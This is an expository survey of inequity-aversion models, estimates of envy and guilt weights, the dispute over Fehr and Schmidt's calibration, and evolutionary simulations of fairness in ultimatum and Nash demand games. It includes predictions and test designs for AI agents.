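Fehr and Schmidt compared different groups of people in different games. A model can pass such a test while being wrong about nearly every individual, provided the errors cancel out. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games and could analyse 61 of them individually.

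Blanco and colleagues estimated each person's envy weight, α, from a list of ultimatum offers to accept or reject. An ordinary dictator game shows only whether the guilt weight, β, is above or below 1/2, so they designed a more precise one. Each person chose 21 times between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and an equal split, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. Someone who is indifferent between the £20 and an equal split of £12 each has β = 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. The envy weights were close to what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The guilt weights were higher, with 56% of people at 0.5 or above compared with the assumed 40%. The two weights were uncorrelated, and 23 of the 61 people had a higher guilt weight than envy weight, which the model rules out.

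The model predicted the total number of equal offers better than it predicted who would make them. It predicted that the 33 people with β above 1/2 would offer half in the ultimatum game. Twenty-nine people offered half, but only 18 of them were among the 33. The public-good game showed the same pattern. The model predicted that 20 people would contribute nothing because their guilt weights were low enough. Seventeen people contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 did contribute.

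A sequential prisoner's dilemma gave the reverse result. After the first player had cooperated, 16 of the 20 people with low guilt weights defected, compared with 22 of the other 41. Individuals with low guilt weights were more likely to defect, as the model predicted, but it had predicted 20 defections in total and there were 38. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different motives matter in different games, and that a person may have one motive strongly and another weakly. If so, weights fitted in one game should predict behaviour only in games that trigger the same motives.

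The same caution applies to AI agents. Researchers can estimate α and β for each agent in one set of games, predict its choices in a game they held back, and check the predictions for each agent separately. Offers are a poor source for β because, given the acceptance thresholds that Blanco and colleagues' subjects set, a proposer with no guilt would have earned the most by offering half.

### The dispute over the calibration

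Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the inequity-aversion literature as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They objected that ultimatum data do not determine the distribution of weights that Fehr and Schmidt had used to explain other games, and that Fehr and Schmidt changed this distribution in later papers. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed the distribution was unique and had called their own test "rather crude". They wrote that they had changed it because contract games with four types of player were too tedious to solve. In the simplified version, 60% of players have no envy or guilt and 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6.

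That simplification removes any clear reason for selfish proposers to make decent offers in an ultimatum game, and such offers are one of the main facts the model is meant to explain. In the simplified population, 60% of responders accept anything and the rest accept only offers of 0.4 or more. A selfish proposer would therefore earn 0.60 on average by offering either almost nothing or 0.4. With the original distribution, offering almost nothing earns only 0.30.

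Binmore and Shaked also complained that, for public-good games with punishment, Fehr and Schmidt had compared the model with the treatment that produced the most cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt replied that less cooperation would not contradict the model, because it allows equilibria with any contribution from nothing to everything. This is correct, but it means that the high contributions were only a weak test of the model.

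Fehr and Schmidt's criticism of Binmore and Shaked's alternative is stronger. That alternative explains behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory, but it does not specify which norm a given situation will trigger, so almost any result fits. Fehr and Schmidt object that an approach "consistent with any outcome explains nothing". In a rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked wrote that neither of the two published replies had disputed any of their factual claims. So it makes sense to rely on the qualitative results of Fehr and Schmidt's model, many of which hold for any distribution of weights, and to treat the numbers as illustrative.

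### What two decades of estimates add up to

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pools 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average is 0.467 for α (envy), with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and 0.331 for β (guilt), with a 95% range of 0.266 to 0.396. The original calibration implies averages of 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β, so its value for guilt is close to the pooled estimate, but its value for envy is nearly twice as high. Correcting for possible publication bias lowers the average α to 0.340 and raises the average β to 0.400, which makes guilt stronger than envy.

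The individual estimates vary a lot. About 40% of those for α are zero or negative, which means that participants in many samples did not mind being behind, or even liked the other player to do well. Where a study estimated both weights, envy (α) exceeded guilt (β) in only 57 of 140 pairs. Strategic games give higher estimates of α and lower estimates of β than decisions that one person makes alone. An AI agent's α from an ultimatum game should therefore be compared with human estimates from ultimatum games rather than with the pooled average.

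Averages also hide variation among responders, which can change what proposers offer. An α of 0.467 gives a rejection threshold of 0.24. If every responder had that α, a selfish proposer would offer 24% and nobody would refuse. In a mixed population with the same average, a selfish proposer may well offer more, because some responders would reject 24%. Researchers comparing AI agents with people should therefore report the whole distribution. They should also check the sign convention, since some papers that build on Charness and Rabin write the formula so that a negative α means envy.

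### Predictions for AI agents

The derivations give different predictions for four kinds of agent. The table assumes each agent knows the other's threshold and plays a payoff-only agent twice, once in each role. An entry of 0 means the smallest possible amount.

| Agent | Offer to a payoff-only responder | Smallest offer it accepts | Gift as dictator | Average payoff against a payoff-only agent |
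|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-only (α = 0, β = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Guilt without envy (α = 0, β = 0.6) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Envy without guilt (α = 1, β = 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both (α = 1, β = 0.6) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.42 |

An agent with guilt but no envy is generous and easy to exploit. It offers half when it proposes and accepts any offer when it responds. Two such agents would split everything evenly, so a test that only pairs copies of the same model would make them look perfectly fair. But when one of them plays a payoff-only agent, the payoff-only agent ends up with three times as much across the two roles. Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions exclude this type, but Blanco and colleagues' results suggest that people with more guilt than envy are common, and there is no reason to rule it out for machines.

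An agent with envy but no guilt does better than the payoff-only agent because its readiness to refuse forces the proposer to offer a third. Two agents with α = 4 and no guilt would offer each other 4/9, a near-equal split that depends entirely on the threat of rejection. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject, their offers should fall to zero. The envious agent's advantage depends on the proposer knowing its rejection threshold. If a proposer unaware of the threshold offers 0.2, the agent refuses and forgoes the 0.2 that a payoff-only responder would have accepted.

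Competition can make fair-minded agents behave like selfish ones. As in the market experiment with nine proposers, competing proposers should raise their offers until the responder gets everything, whatever weight they put on inequity. Two proposers are enough, so researchers could test this prediction with the two most inequity-averse agents they can find.

Competition among responders is more revealing, because the effect should grow with their number. If n counts all the players, including the proposer, the highest offer that identical responders can hold out for is

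α/[(1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β]

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, a lone responder can demand up to 33% of the sum. This share falls to 29% with two competing responders, 22% with five and 15% with ten. If even one of the competing responders has α = 0, it falls to zero, because the others can no longer prevent an unequal result by refusing. In an experiment with five competing responders that Fehr and Schmidt cite, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth round, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

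Competition among responders should also change what guilty proposers offer. A proposer gives money to one of several competing responders only if its β is above (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of players. This threshold is 1/2 with one responder and 2/3 with two. An agent with β = 0.6 should therefore offer half when there is one responder, but nothing when there are two who will accept any offer. An agent that has only learned to say "half" would still offer half, so adding a second responder is an easy way to test whether an agent's offers reflect inequity aversion or a learned habit.

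Fairness should matter again if the winning proposer can withdraw its offer after the responder accepts it, leaving everyone with nothing. An envious proposer that has offered nearly everything would withdraw, so a responder who expects this may prefer an even split to a larger offer. Agents that care only about their own payoffs would behave the same with or without the right to withdraw.

The model also predicts that the size of the total does not affect which shares a responder accepts, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies every utility by 1,000. The Indian villagers who accepted small shares of very large sums did not fit this prediction. If an AI responder also accepts smaller shares as the total grows, a single α cannot describe its behavior.

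Fehr and Schmidt write that their model does not explain why the weights α and β are positive or how play changes over time. The same weights would fit an agent whose fairness was built in, inherited or emergent. The payoffs in the table suggest that, if agents that earn more leave more copies, guilt without envy should disappear among payoff-only agents. Envy could spread if proposers learn which agents will reject their offers, but whether they learn this depends on how agents meet, copy each other and make mistakes, which the utility function does not include.

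## Simulating an evolving population that plays the ultimatum game

An envy weight describes how strongly an agent resists a small offer, but it does not explain how that resistance arose. Evolutionary simulations start with agents that value only their own payoff. Each agent has a fixed offer and a fixed minimum it will accept, and agents that earn more leave more copies. In the simplest version, offers fall nearly to the minimum. Researchers have obtained fairer offers by adding noise, reputations, play between neighbours, spite or repeated play, but each addition works only under conditions that a population of AI agents may not meet.

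### The algorithm

Agent i's strategy is its offer and threshold, (pᵢ, qᵢ). A basic simulation runs as follows.

1. Give every agent a random offer and a random threshold between 0 and 1.
2. Pair the agents at random and let each pair play once in each role.
3. Work out the payoffs: 1 − pᵢ for the proposer and pᵢ for the responder if pᵢ ≥ qⱼ, and 0 for both otherwise.
4. After many games, pick two agents, i and j, and compare their average payoffs, Wᵢ and Wⱼ. Agent i copies j's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[k(Wᵢ − Wⱼ)]).
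5. With a small probability, called the mutation rate, change the copied offer or threshold.
6. Repeat for thousands of generations, recording every offer, threshold and refusal.

The number k is the strength of selection. If j earns 0.1 more per game than i, i copies j 52% of the time when k = 1, 73% of the time when k = 10, and almost always when k = 100. Instead of copying, some researchers use births and deaths, with agents that have higher payoffs leaving more offspring. For AI agents, either rule could represent developers who keep reusing the versions that earned the most.

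*Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) simulated 1,000 agents playing the ultimatum game for 10,000 generations, with a million games per generation and mutations of at most 0.005. Offers ended up low and thresholds almost zero. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) used 10,000 agents whose offers and thresholds were multiples of 0.1. Mean offers settled at about 0.2 when agents started with random strategies and about 0.1 when they all started at zero.

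### Why offers fall

A responder never earns less by lowering its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.4, it accepts all the same offers and also earns from those between 0.2 and 0.4. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that under selection alone, responders evolve to accept every positive offer. Proposers then gain by offering less.

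A fair population can decay in the same way, but chance has to start the process. In the earlier example, the total is 10, proposers offer 5 or 2, and offering 5 earns more when over 3/8 of responders are strict, meaning that they refuse 2. If a share m of proposers offer 2, strict responders earn an average of 2m less per game than lenient ones, who accept it.

Suppose 60% of responders are strict and half of the proposers offer 2. A fair proposer earns 5, while one who offers 2 earns 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 on average, so low offers become rarer. Strict responders earn 2.5 on average and lenient ones earn 3.5, so strict responders become rarer too. If low offers disappear before the share of strict responders falls to 3/8, every pair splits evenly.

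But now m is 0, so strict and lenient responders earn the same, and the share of strict responders changes at random as agents copy one another. Biologists call this neutral drift. The share may eventually fall below 3/8. If it reaches 30%, a mutant that offers 2 earns 5.6 instead of 5, and low offers spread. Strict responders lose 2 each time they reject a low offer, so they then disappear as well.

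The population can lose the fair split through drift alone, but recovering it is much harder. When every proposer offers 2, a strict responder earns nothing in that role, so selection acts strongly against strictness. Drift would have to raise the share of strict responders above 3/8 despite this selection before offering 5 earned more than offering 2.

Debove, Baumard and André (2016), in *Models of the Evolution of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*, sorted the proposed explanations for fair offers into six families: alternating roles, reputation, noise, spite, spatial structure and empathy. Empathy models assume that agents offer exactly what they would accept, but Ichinose and Sayama object that people typically don't do this. In the other families, selection can maintain responders who refuse low offers if refusing sometimes benefits them. Otherwise, something else has to keep replacing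 these responders.

### Noise that keeps producing refusals

Gale and colleagues added noise to learning. In their model, the share xᵢ of proposers who offer i changes at the rate

ẋᵢ = (1 − u)(πᵢ − π̄)xᵢ + u(1/n − xᵢ)

where πᵢ is the payoff from offering i, π̄ is the average proposer's payoff, n is the number of possible offers and u is the mutation rate. The first term makes offers with above-average payoffs spread. The second pushes every offer towards the same share, 1/n. A matching equation describes the responders.

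In the game with offers of 5 and 2, this noise has two opposing effects. It keeps creating strict responders, which supports fair offers, but it also keeps creating low offers, which hurt strict responders. Let s be the share of strict responders, and let u_P and u_R be the mutation rates of proposers and responders. If both rates are small and s is above 3/8, low offers settle at a share of about u_P/[2(8s − 3)]. The share of strict responders is then steady when

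u_P · s(1 − s)/(8s − 3) = u_R · (1/2 − s)

The left side is the loss of strict responders to selection, and the right side is their replacement by mutation. If responders and proposers mutate at the same rate, no value of s balances the equation, and fair offers collapse. The equation balances only if responders mutate at least 7.9 times as often as proposers. If they mutate ten times as often, 47% of responders stay strict, which is enough to make fair offers profitable.

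Gale and colleagues defend unequal noise by arguing that agents with less at stake have less reason to retain what they have learned. A responder who refuses 1 out of 10 loses only 1, while a proposer who offers 1 to a responder with a threshold of 2 loses the 8 it could have kept by offering 2. This is plausible for agents that learn, but it is an assumption about how they learn, so researchers need to check it for the agents they are studying.

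Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Fairness in the One-Shot Anonymous Ultimatum Game*, obtained higher offers by weakening selection. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) describe that simulation in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. Each of 100 agents plays all the others in both roles, and its chance of reproducing is proportional to exp(kπ), where k is the strength of selection and π is the agent's average payoff. Mutants draw a new offer and a new threshold at random from the whole range between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 0.5 more than another is 148 times as likely to reproduce when k = 10, but only 1.0005 times as likely when k = 0.001. As k falls, average offers and thresholds rise towards one half.

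Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that these averages rise mainly because the mutations are biased. If everyone offers 0.1, nine out of ten random mutants offer more. When they reran the simulation with mutations of at most 0.1 in either direction, average offers and thresholds fell, and returned to human levels only under even weaker selection. They found the same bias in Gale and colleagues' model.

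Very weak selection can also produce a fair average without a fair population. When k and the mutation rate are both 0.001, nearly all agents share one strategy, but that strategy drifts across the whole range over time. The average offer is below the average threshold almost as often as above it. A long-run mean of 0.5 therefore includes periods when offers are tiny, when they are huge, and when responders refuse nearly every offer.

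The distribution of thresholds gives a further test. If refusing only lowers the responder's payoff, selection should make high thresholds rarer than low ones, with zero the most common. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies that asked people for their thresholds or their answers to every offer, and found fewer thresholds below 0.25 than between 0.25 and 0.5. They conclude that no model in which refusals only lower the responder's payoff can explain human behaviour. AI agents need not resemble people, but if their thresholds become steadily rarer from zero upwards, noise may be all that maintains the thresholds above zero.

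Noise can also affect individual decisions. Ichinose and Sayama drew each offer and threshold from a normal distribution around the agent's inherited value. As they increased the standard deviation, offers rose because proposers needed a safety margin, but thresholds hardly changed. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on both sides, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, a proposer's average offer must be about 0.23 above the responder's average threshold for 95% of offers to be accepted. Random variation in AI agents' answers may therefore be enough to attract generous offers.

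### When proposers know who will refuse

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, made refusals profitable by giving responders a reputation. A proposer makes its standard offer unless it knows that the responder has accepted less before, in which case it offers the lowest amount it knows that responder accepted. Accepting a small offer now can therefore lead to small offers later.

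Thresholds stop drifting downwards if even a few proposers know the responder's threshold. Suppose the total is 10, a share v of proposers are informed and offer exactly the responder's threshold, and the rest offer 3. A responder with a threshold of 1 earns 3 − 2v on average, and one with a threshold of 3 earns 3. If v is 0, both earn the same, and thresholds can drift. If v is 0.2, the responder with the lower threshold earns 2.6, so selection favours the higher one. A threshold of 4 earns 4v, which is better than 3 only if more than three-quarters of proposers are informed. But as thresholds gather near 3, mutations push some above it. Uninformed proposers then gain by offering slightly more, and thresholds can rise further.

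In Akdeniz and van Veelen's more general version, a proposer sees the responder's threshold with a fixed probability, and the proposer's willingness to match that threshold also evolves. As this probability increased from zero, thresholds rose, and offers by uninformed proposers then rose too. When proposers always see the threshold, the bargaining advantage shifts to the responder, whose threshold is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A proposer maximizes its own payoff by meeting any demand that leaves it something.

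Reputation therefore explains why offers rise, but not why they would stop at half. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which the offer p and the acceptance threshold q add up to at most 1, so if both rise together, they stop at 0.5. Akdeniz and van Veelen dropped this rule. They suggest that responders would not get more than half in practice because proposers move first and can commit more easily, but their simulation doesn't include this competition to commit. Simulations of AI agents with public records should therefore allow offers above half, to test where they settle.

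AI agents could also learn each other's thresholds without a public record. For example, if two agents run on the same model, one could test a copy of the other before making an offer. But a lenient responder gains by hiding its threshold, so how much proposers know may change as agents adapt.

### Spite

*The Evolution of Fairness Through Spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) considers four strategies in a game with one low and one fair offer. The table shows their payoffs when two agents play once in each role, with a total of 10 and offers of 2 or 5.

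| Strategy | Against selfish | Against fair | Against altruistic | Against spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: offers 2, accepts anything | 10 | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Fair: offers 5, refuses 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Altruistic: offers 5, accepts anything | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Spiteful: offers 2, refuses 2 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, introduced such strategies one at a time into finite populations under weak selection. With only selfish and fair agents, neither type had an advantage. Adding altruists put the selfish agents ahead, and then adding spiteful agents restored the tie. The payoffs in the table explain these results. Selfish and fair agents each earn 15 in total against one selfish and one fair opponent. An altruist adds 13 to the selfish agent's total but only 10 to the fair agent's. A spiteful agent adds 2 to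 the selfish agent's total and 5 to the fair agent's, bringing both to 30.

Altruists are generous, but they make stinginess profitable because they always accept low offers. Spiteful agents make stinginess less profitable. However, they earn nothing from one another, so they cannot do well once they are common. Fair agents did better than selfish ones only when Zhang and Fu also added offers above half and agents who refused any unequal split, even a generous one. Many simulations exclude such agents because each responder accepts any offer above a single threshold.

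### Neighbours and groups

In a well-mixed population any agent can meet any other, while in spatial models agents play with and copy only their neighbours, so similar strategies form clusters. In *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) placed agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and agents copied the intervals containing a successful neighbour's offer and threshold. With three or five intervals, two strategies survived, both with the lowest possible threshold. With more intervals, a single strategy took over the grid. The table gives the midpoints of the most frequent winners.

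| Number of intervals | Winning offer | Winning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The simulation with spatial structure produced offers of about a third with eleven intervals, but almost equal splits with 161. Giving AI agents only a few offers to choose from may therefore hide fairness that would appear with more options.

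Fairness in spatial models can also be temporary. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* describes separate populations of proposers and responders under strong selection. A generous proposer and a strict responder at the same site can spread together, and offers and thresholds occasionally rise sharply. They then fall and tend to converge to around 0.05.

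Schank and Miller divided their population into groups of at most 20 to 100 agents. To reproduce, an agent had to accumulate a set amount of resources and wait a minimum time since its last offspring. With both groups and a waiting time, mean offers rose above 0.4, and mean thresholds were 0.16 to 0.20 lower than offers. With groups but no waiting time, mean offers were about 0.3. In well-mixed populations, the waiting time made almost no difference.

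They explain this by comparing what an agent gains from a stingy offer with what its group loses from a refusal. A refused offer destroys resources, so groups with many refusals produce fewer offspring. The gestation period limits how much a stingy agent benefits from its extra resources, because the agent can't reproduce any sooner. Software has no gestation period, so this explanation would apply to AI agents only if something else limited the reward for high earnings, such as a cap on how often developers copy the best performer.

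The result also depends on how scarce resources are. When reproduction required 6% fewer resources, offers in the smallest groups with the longest waiting times rose to 0.87, which is as far from an equal split as an offer of 0.13. In larger groups with long waiting times, a surplus often lowered offers instead.

### Playing the same partner again

In the full version of their model, Ichinose and Sayama let a pair play again, with probability r, whenever the responder refused. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 and would accept a next offer of 4 gains on average if r is above one half. In their simulations, thresholds rose along with offers once r reached about 0.8, provided that individual decisions were noisy, because without noise the proposer would repeat the same offer. The agents needed no memory of earlier rounds for this to happen. With r close to 1 and enough noise, typical thresholds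 rose above typical offers, since responders lost almost nothing by refusing.

Longer relationships do not always favour fairness. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) modelled separate populations of proposers and responders. In each round, the proposer offers either half or a low amount l, while the responder simultaneously demands one of those amounts. They fail to agree only if the proposer offers l and the responder demands half. Each agent reacts only to its partner's last move. A "complier", for example, starts with half and then copies that move.

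A complier responder demands half in the first round, so it rejects an unfair proposer's low offer, but it accepts low offers from then on. If δ is the probability of another round, the unfair proposer earns an average of δ(1 − l) per round, compared with 1/2 for a fair proposer. Being unfair therefore earns more when δ is greater than 1/[2(1 − l)]. For l = 0.05, this critical value is 0.526, which corresponds to an average game length of just over two rounds. In longer games, the unfair proposer gains more from the later rounds than it loses from the first refusal.

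Responders that always demand half can protect fair offers in games of any length. But while every proposer offers half, these responders earn the same as compliers, so compliers can drift into the population. In a long game, unfair proposers can then exploit the compliers. Mandal and colleagues also simulated finite populations that began entirely unfair. Fairness emerged, but under stronger selection it was less common in long games than in short ones, and it declined as the populations grew. These agents remember only one round, so the result may not hold for AI agents that keep a full record of their interactions.

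### Artificial agents among imitating humans

In the simulations described so far, every agent can change its strategy. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) adds a minority of artificial agents whose strategy is fixed. In its main simulations, the 100 "human" agents compare only payoffs and copy higher earners, and one in ten interactions is with an artificial agent. The artificial agents are more likely to accept higher offers, and they accept an offer of 0.25 half the time. When proposing, they estimate the lowest offer each "human" will accept and offer exactly that amount, so "humans" that demand more earn more from them.

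Depending on where the humans start, the population can reach three outcomes:

- Human offers and thresholds settle at the same positive level.
- Both fall to zero, as they would without the artificial agents.
- Human thresholds rise to the maximum while offers settle at a lower level. Humans then refuse one another's offers and make deals only with the artificial agents.

Cimpeanu and Stewart call the third outcome an unintended consequence. It arises because the artificial agents reward high thresholds more than they reward high offers. Once thresholds are above the usual human offer, a human who offers slightly more still can't reach a deal with another human, so only the artificial agents' responses affect how much humans offer.

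The first outcome is possible only if the artificial agents distinguish sharply between offers. The equilibrium condition implies that their acceptance rate must rise from about 12% to 88% as the offer increases by only 0.08. If the acceptance rate rises twice as steeply, humans settle at about 0.27, just above the artificial agents' own standard and far below half. Setting that standard at 0.5 instead removes the unintended outcome, leaving only complete selfishness or complete equality.

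Humans might behave differently if they knew that their partner was artificial. In that case, the artificial agent in this model does best by either always or never revealing that it is artificial, depending on how humans react and how well it can estimate their thresholds. A small group of agents can spread fairness among learners that don't value it, but the designer built the fairness standard into those agents. Unlike many real people, the simulated humans also don't start out ready to refuse low offers, so real people might respond differently.

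### Checking that fairness comes from the game

The researcher can first run the simulation with selection strength, k, set to zero. Payoffs then have no effect, so any offers that appear come from mutation, the range of possible strategies or the starting state. If offers average 0.5 in this run and 0.45 under weak selection, bargaining did not produce the near-equal offers and only lowered them slightly. The researcher can then increase k in steps to see whether near-equal offers survive once payoffs strongly influence which agents leave copies. Each step should record how much offers vary between agents at one moment and how much the average varies over time, because a shared norm requires agents to agree with one another for long periods.

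The next runs should vary the size and rate of mutations. Small mutations around the parent's value remove most of the upward bias, but some remains near zero because offers can't go lower. Averages alone can hide the effect of the mutation rate. When Schank and Miller raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 in small groups, the mean offer and threshold still looked similar to human ones, but responders rejected over 27% of offers of at least half, compared with about 4% in human experiments.

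The starting state matters because a random population includes many responders who reject low offers. If acceptance thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an offer of p succeeds with probability p and earns the proposer p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is one half. *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness* (Chen, Belmonte and Griffin, 2020) simulates agents that start this way and then move towards the strategies of richer agents, with no mutation. Offers mostly settled between 0.42 and 0.54 when the cost of living was low, and between 0.28 and 0.41 when it was high. The agents can converge on generous offers before thresholds have fallen, and without mutation no new variation arises to change those offers afterwards.

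Starting every agent at zero, with mutation switched on, is a more demanding test of emergence. Some of Schank and Miller's grouped populations passed, with offers above 0.4, but others seemed to stay at 0.3 or 0.2, especially when groups could grow to 100 agents. Researchers should report how many runs reached fair offers as well as the average across runs.

Seemingly minor programming choices need the same treatment. When a group has an odd number of agents, one has no partner. Schank and Miller tried four rules for this agent, including leaving it out and letting it play someone who had already played. The choice of rule changed offers substantially in the smallest groups but much less in larger ones.

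The last test is invasion by selfish strategies, and the order in which they arrive matters. If all responders are strict when a researcher adds a few agents that offer 2, those agents earn nothing from their offers and disappear, so the norm looks stable. In a harder test, the researcher first replaces some strict responders with lenient ones, who earn as much while all offers are fair, and only then adds the low offers. In the game with offers of 5 and 2, the norm fails once more than 5/8 of responders are lenient. Researchers can measure this tipping point and how long drift takes to reach it. Drift is slower in larger populations, so a norm that survives 1,000 generations among 10,000 agents may not last that long among 100.

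## Simulating simultaneous demands

In the ultimatum game, lenient responders can drift into a fair population because their willingness to accept low offers doesn't lower their payoff until someone makes one. The Nash demand game avoids this weakness because, if everyone else claims half, an agent that claims less gets less and one that claims more gets nothing. The players move simultaneously, so the game suits agents of equal standing, such as two programs that each reserve hours on a shared machine and both lose the slot if they overbook it.

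Alexander and Skyrms (1999) report in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that people who play this game in the laboratory always split equally. Rationality alone doesn't explain this, since unequal splits can be equilibria too. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) doubt that people often face the game in its pure form, with a referee who confiscates the whole sum if the claims together exceed it. They accept that the game could represent disputes in which the good spoils while the parties argue, or opportunities that the parties can't take until they agree on shares.

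### A fair state and a trap

Suppose agents can claim 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of the total, which makes them modest, fair or greedy.

- A modest agent gets 1/3 whoever it meets.
- A fair agent gets 1/2 unless it meets a greedy one, in which case it gets nothing.
- A greedy agent gets 2/3 if it meets a modest one and nothing otherwise.

If everyone is fair, everyone gets 1/2. A few modest newcomers would get 1/3 and a few greedy ones almost nothing, so both kinds would disappear. No other single claim is stable in this way, because greedy newcomers do well in a modest population and modest newcomers do well in a greedy one.

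But a population can also settle into a mixture of modest and greedy agents. If half are modest and half are greedy, the modest ones earn 1/3, and the greedy ones earn 2/3 half the time, which also averages 1/3. If greedy agents become more common, they meet one another more often and earn less, which restores the balance. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from modest agents and nothing from greedy ones, so it earns 1/4 on average and disappears.

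Every agent in this mixture would earn more in the fair population, but no small group can bring that about by changing its own claims. The mixture also wastes a third of the surplus, because a quarter of meetings are between two greedy agents, who get nothing, and another quarter are between two modest agents, who leave a third unclaimed. A stable way of dividing resources is therefore not necessarily fair, or even efficient.

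### How often agents reach the fair state

The simplest simulation pairs agents at random in a very large population. Each claim's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Biologists call this rule the replicator dynamics. For example, if 20% of agents are modest, 40% fair and 40% greedy, the three groups average payoffs of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.13, and the whole population averages 0.24. The next generation is 28% modest, 50% fair and 22% greedy, so this population is moving towards the fair state.

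Alexander and Skyrms ran this process 100,000 times with ten dimes to divide, starting each run from a random mix of claims.

| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 | 62,209 |
| Some claim 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some claim 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some claim 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some claim 1, others 9 | 38 |

A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The fair state had the largest basin whatever the unit, and between 57% and 63% of runs ended there. The next largest always belonged to the mixture of claims closest to half, which is 49 and 51 for a hundred pennies. A researcher who counts only exact halves would record that outcome as a failure, though few people would call it unfair.

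### Who meets whom

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had earlier found that the trap almost disappears if agents tend to meet others who make the same claim. In his model, an agent whose claim has share x in the population meets another agent making that claim with probability x + e(1 − x), where e is the strength of the correlation. When e was 0.2 or more, nearly every starting mix of the three claims led to the fair state.

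D'Arms and colleagues object that Skyrms gave little reason to expect this correlation. If agents can influence whom they meet, only fair agents have a reason to seek out their own kind, since modest agents get the same from everybody and greedy agents should avoid one another. The trap reappeared when only fair agents sought each other out. When greedy agents also avoided one another, the trap's basin of attraction grew by about 67%, and adding a penalty for searching enlarged it by roughly another 13%.

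A simplified calculation shows why. It treats the formula as each agent's chance of meeting another of its own type. In each row, modest and greedy agents both earn 1/3, so a fair newcomer spreads only if it earns more than 1/3.

| Who sorts, with strength 0.2 | Modest and greedy agents in the mixture | Fair newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50%, 50% | 0.25 |
| Every type seeks its own kind | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.35 |
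| Only fair agents seek their own kind | 50%, 50% | 0.30 |
| Fair agents seek their own kind, greedy agents avoid theirs | 37.5%, 62.5% | 0.25 |

In the last row, the greedy agents' evasion cancels everything that the fair agents gain from finding one another.

Alexander and Skyrms answered the following year that correlation need not be assumed, because it arises by itself when agents deal with their neighbours and copy them. They placed 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent played its eight neighbours, then copied the highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than it had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 for the replicator dynamics. It failed only when fewer than 17 of the 10,000 agents had started out fair.

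Fair division won 9,972 of 10,000 runs on the grid, but only 6,833 when each agent got new random neighbours every generation. A gentler copying rule hardly changed either number, so the fixed neighbourhoods caused the difference, rather than the copying rule.

The payoffs at the edge of a fair cluster explain why it grows. Suppose agents divide ten dimes, and an agent that claims 6 borders three fair agents, which claim 5. Even if its other five neighbours all claim 4, it earns only 30. The fair agents next to it earn 35 and those behind them earn 40, so copying spreads the fair claim outwards. An agent that claims 9 can briefly do better. With five neighbours that claim 1, it earns 45, and everyone around it copies it. But the copies earn nothing from one another, and within three generations the fair cluster is larger than it was before.

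This reply works for agents that stay in place and copy others, but not for the agents D'Arms and colleagues had in mind, which choose partners to increase their own payoffs. AI agents that pick trading partners from an open directory look more like the second kind, and greedy ones could search the whole population for modest partners.

### Adaptive play and the very long run

Copying is not the only way to reach a convention. Young (1993), in *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, has agents respond to what they have seen. The model, which he calls adaptive play, pairs members of two populations, such as buyers and sellers, and repeats these steps:

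1. One member of each population meets the other.
2. Each looks at a sample of the claims that the other population has made recently.
3. Each makes the claim that would earn the most on average against its sample.
4. With a small probability, an agent makes a random claim instead.
5. The new claims enter the record and the oldest ones drop out.

Without the random claims, any division that uses up the whole total can last forever. Random claims make every convention temporary, but some are harder to dislodge than others.

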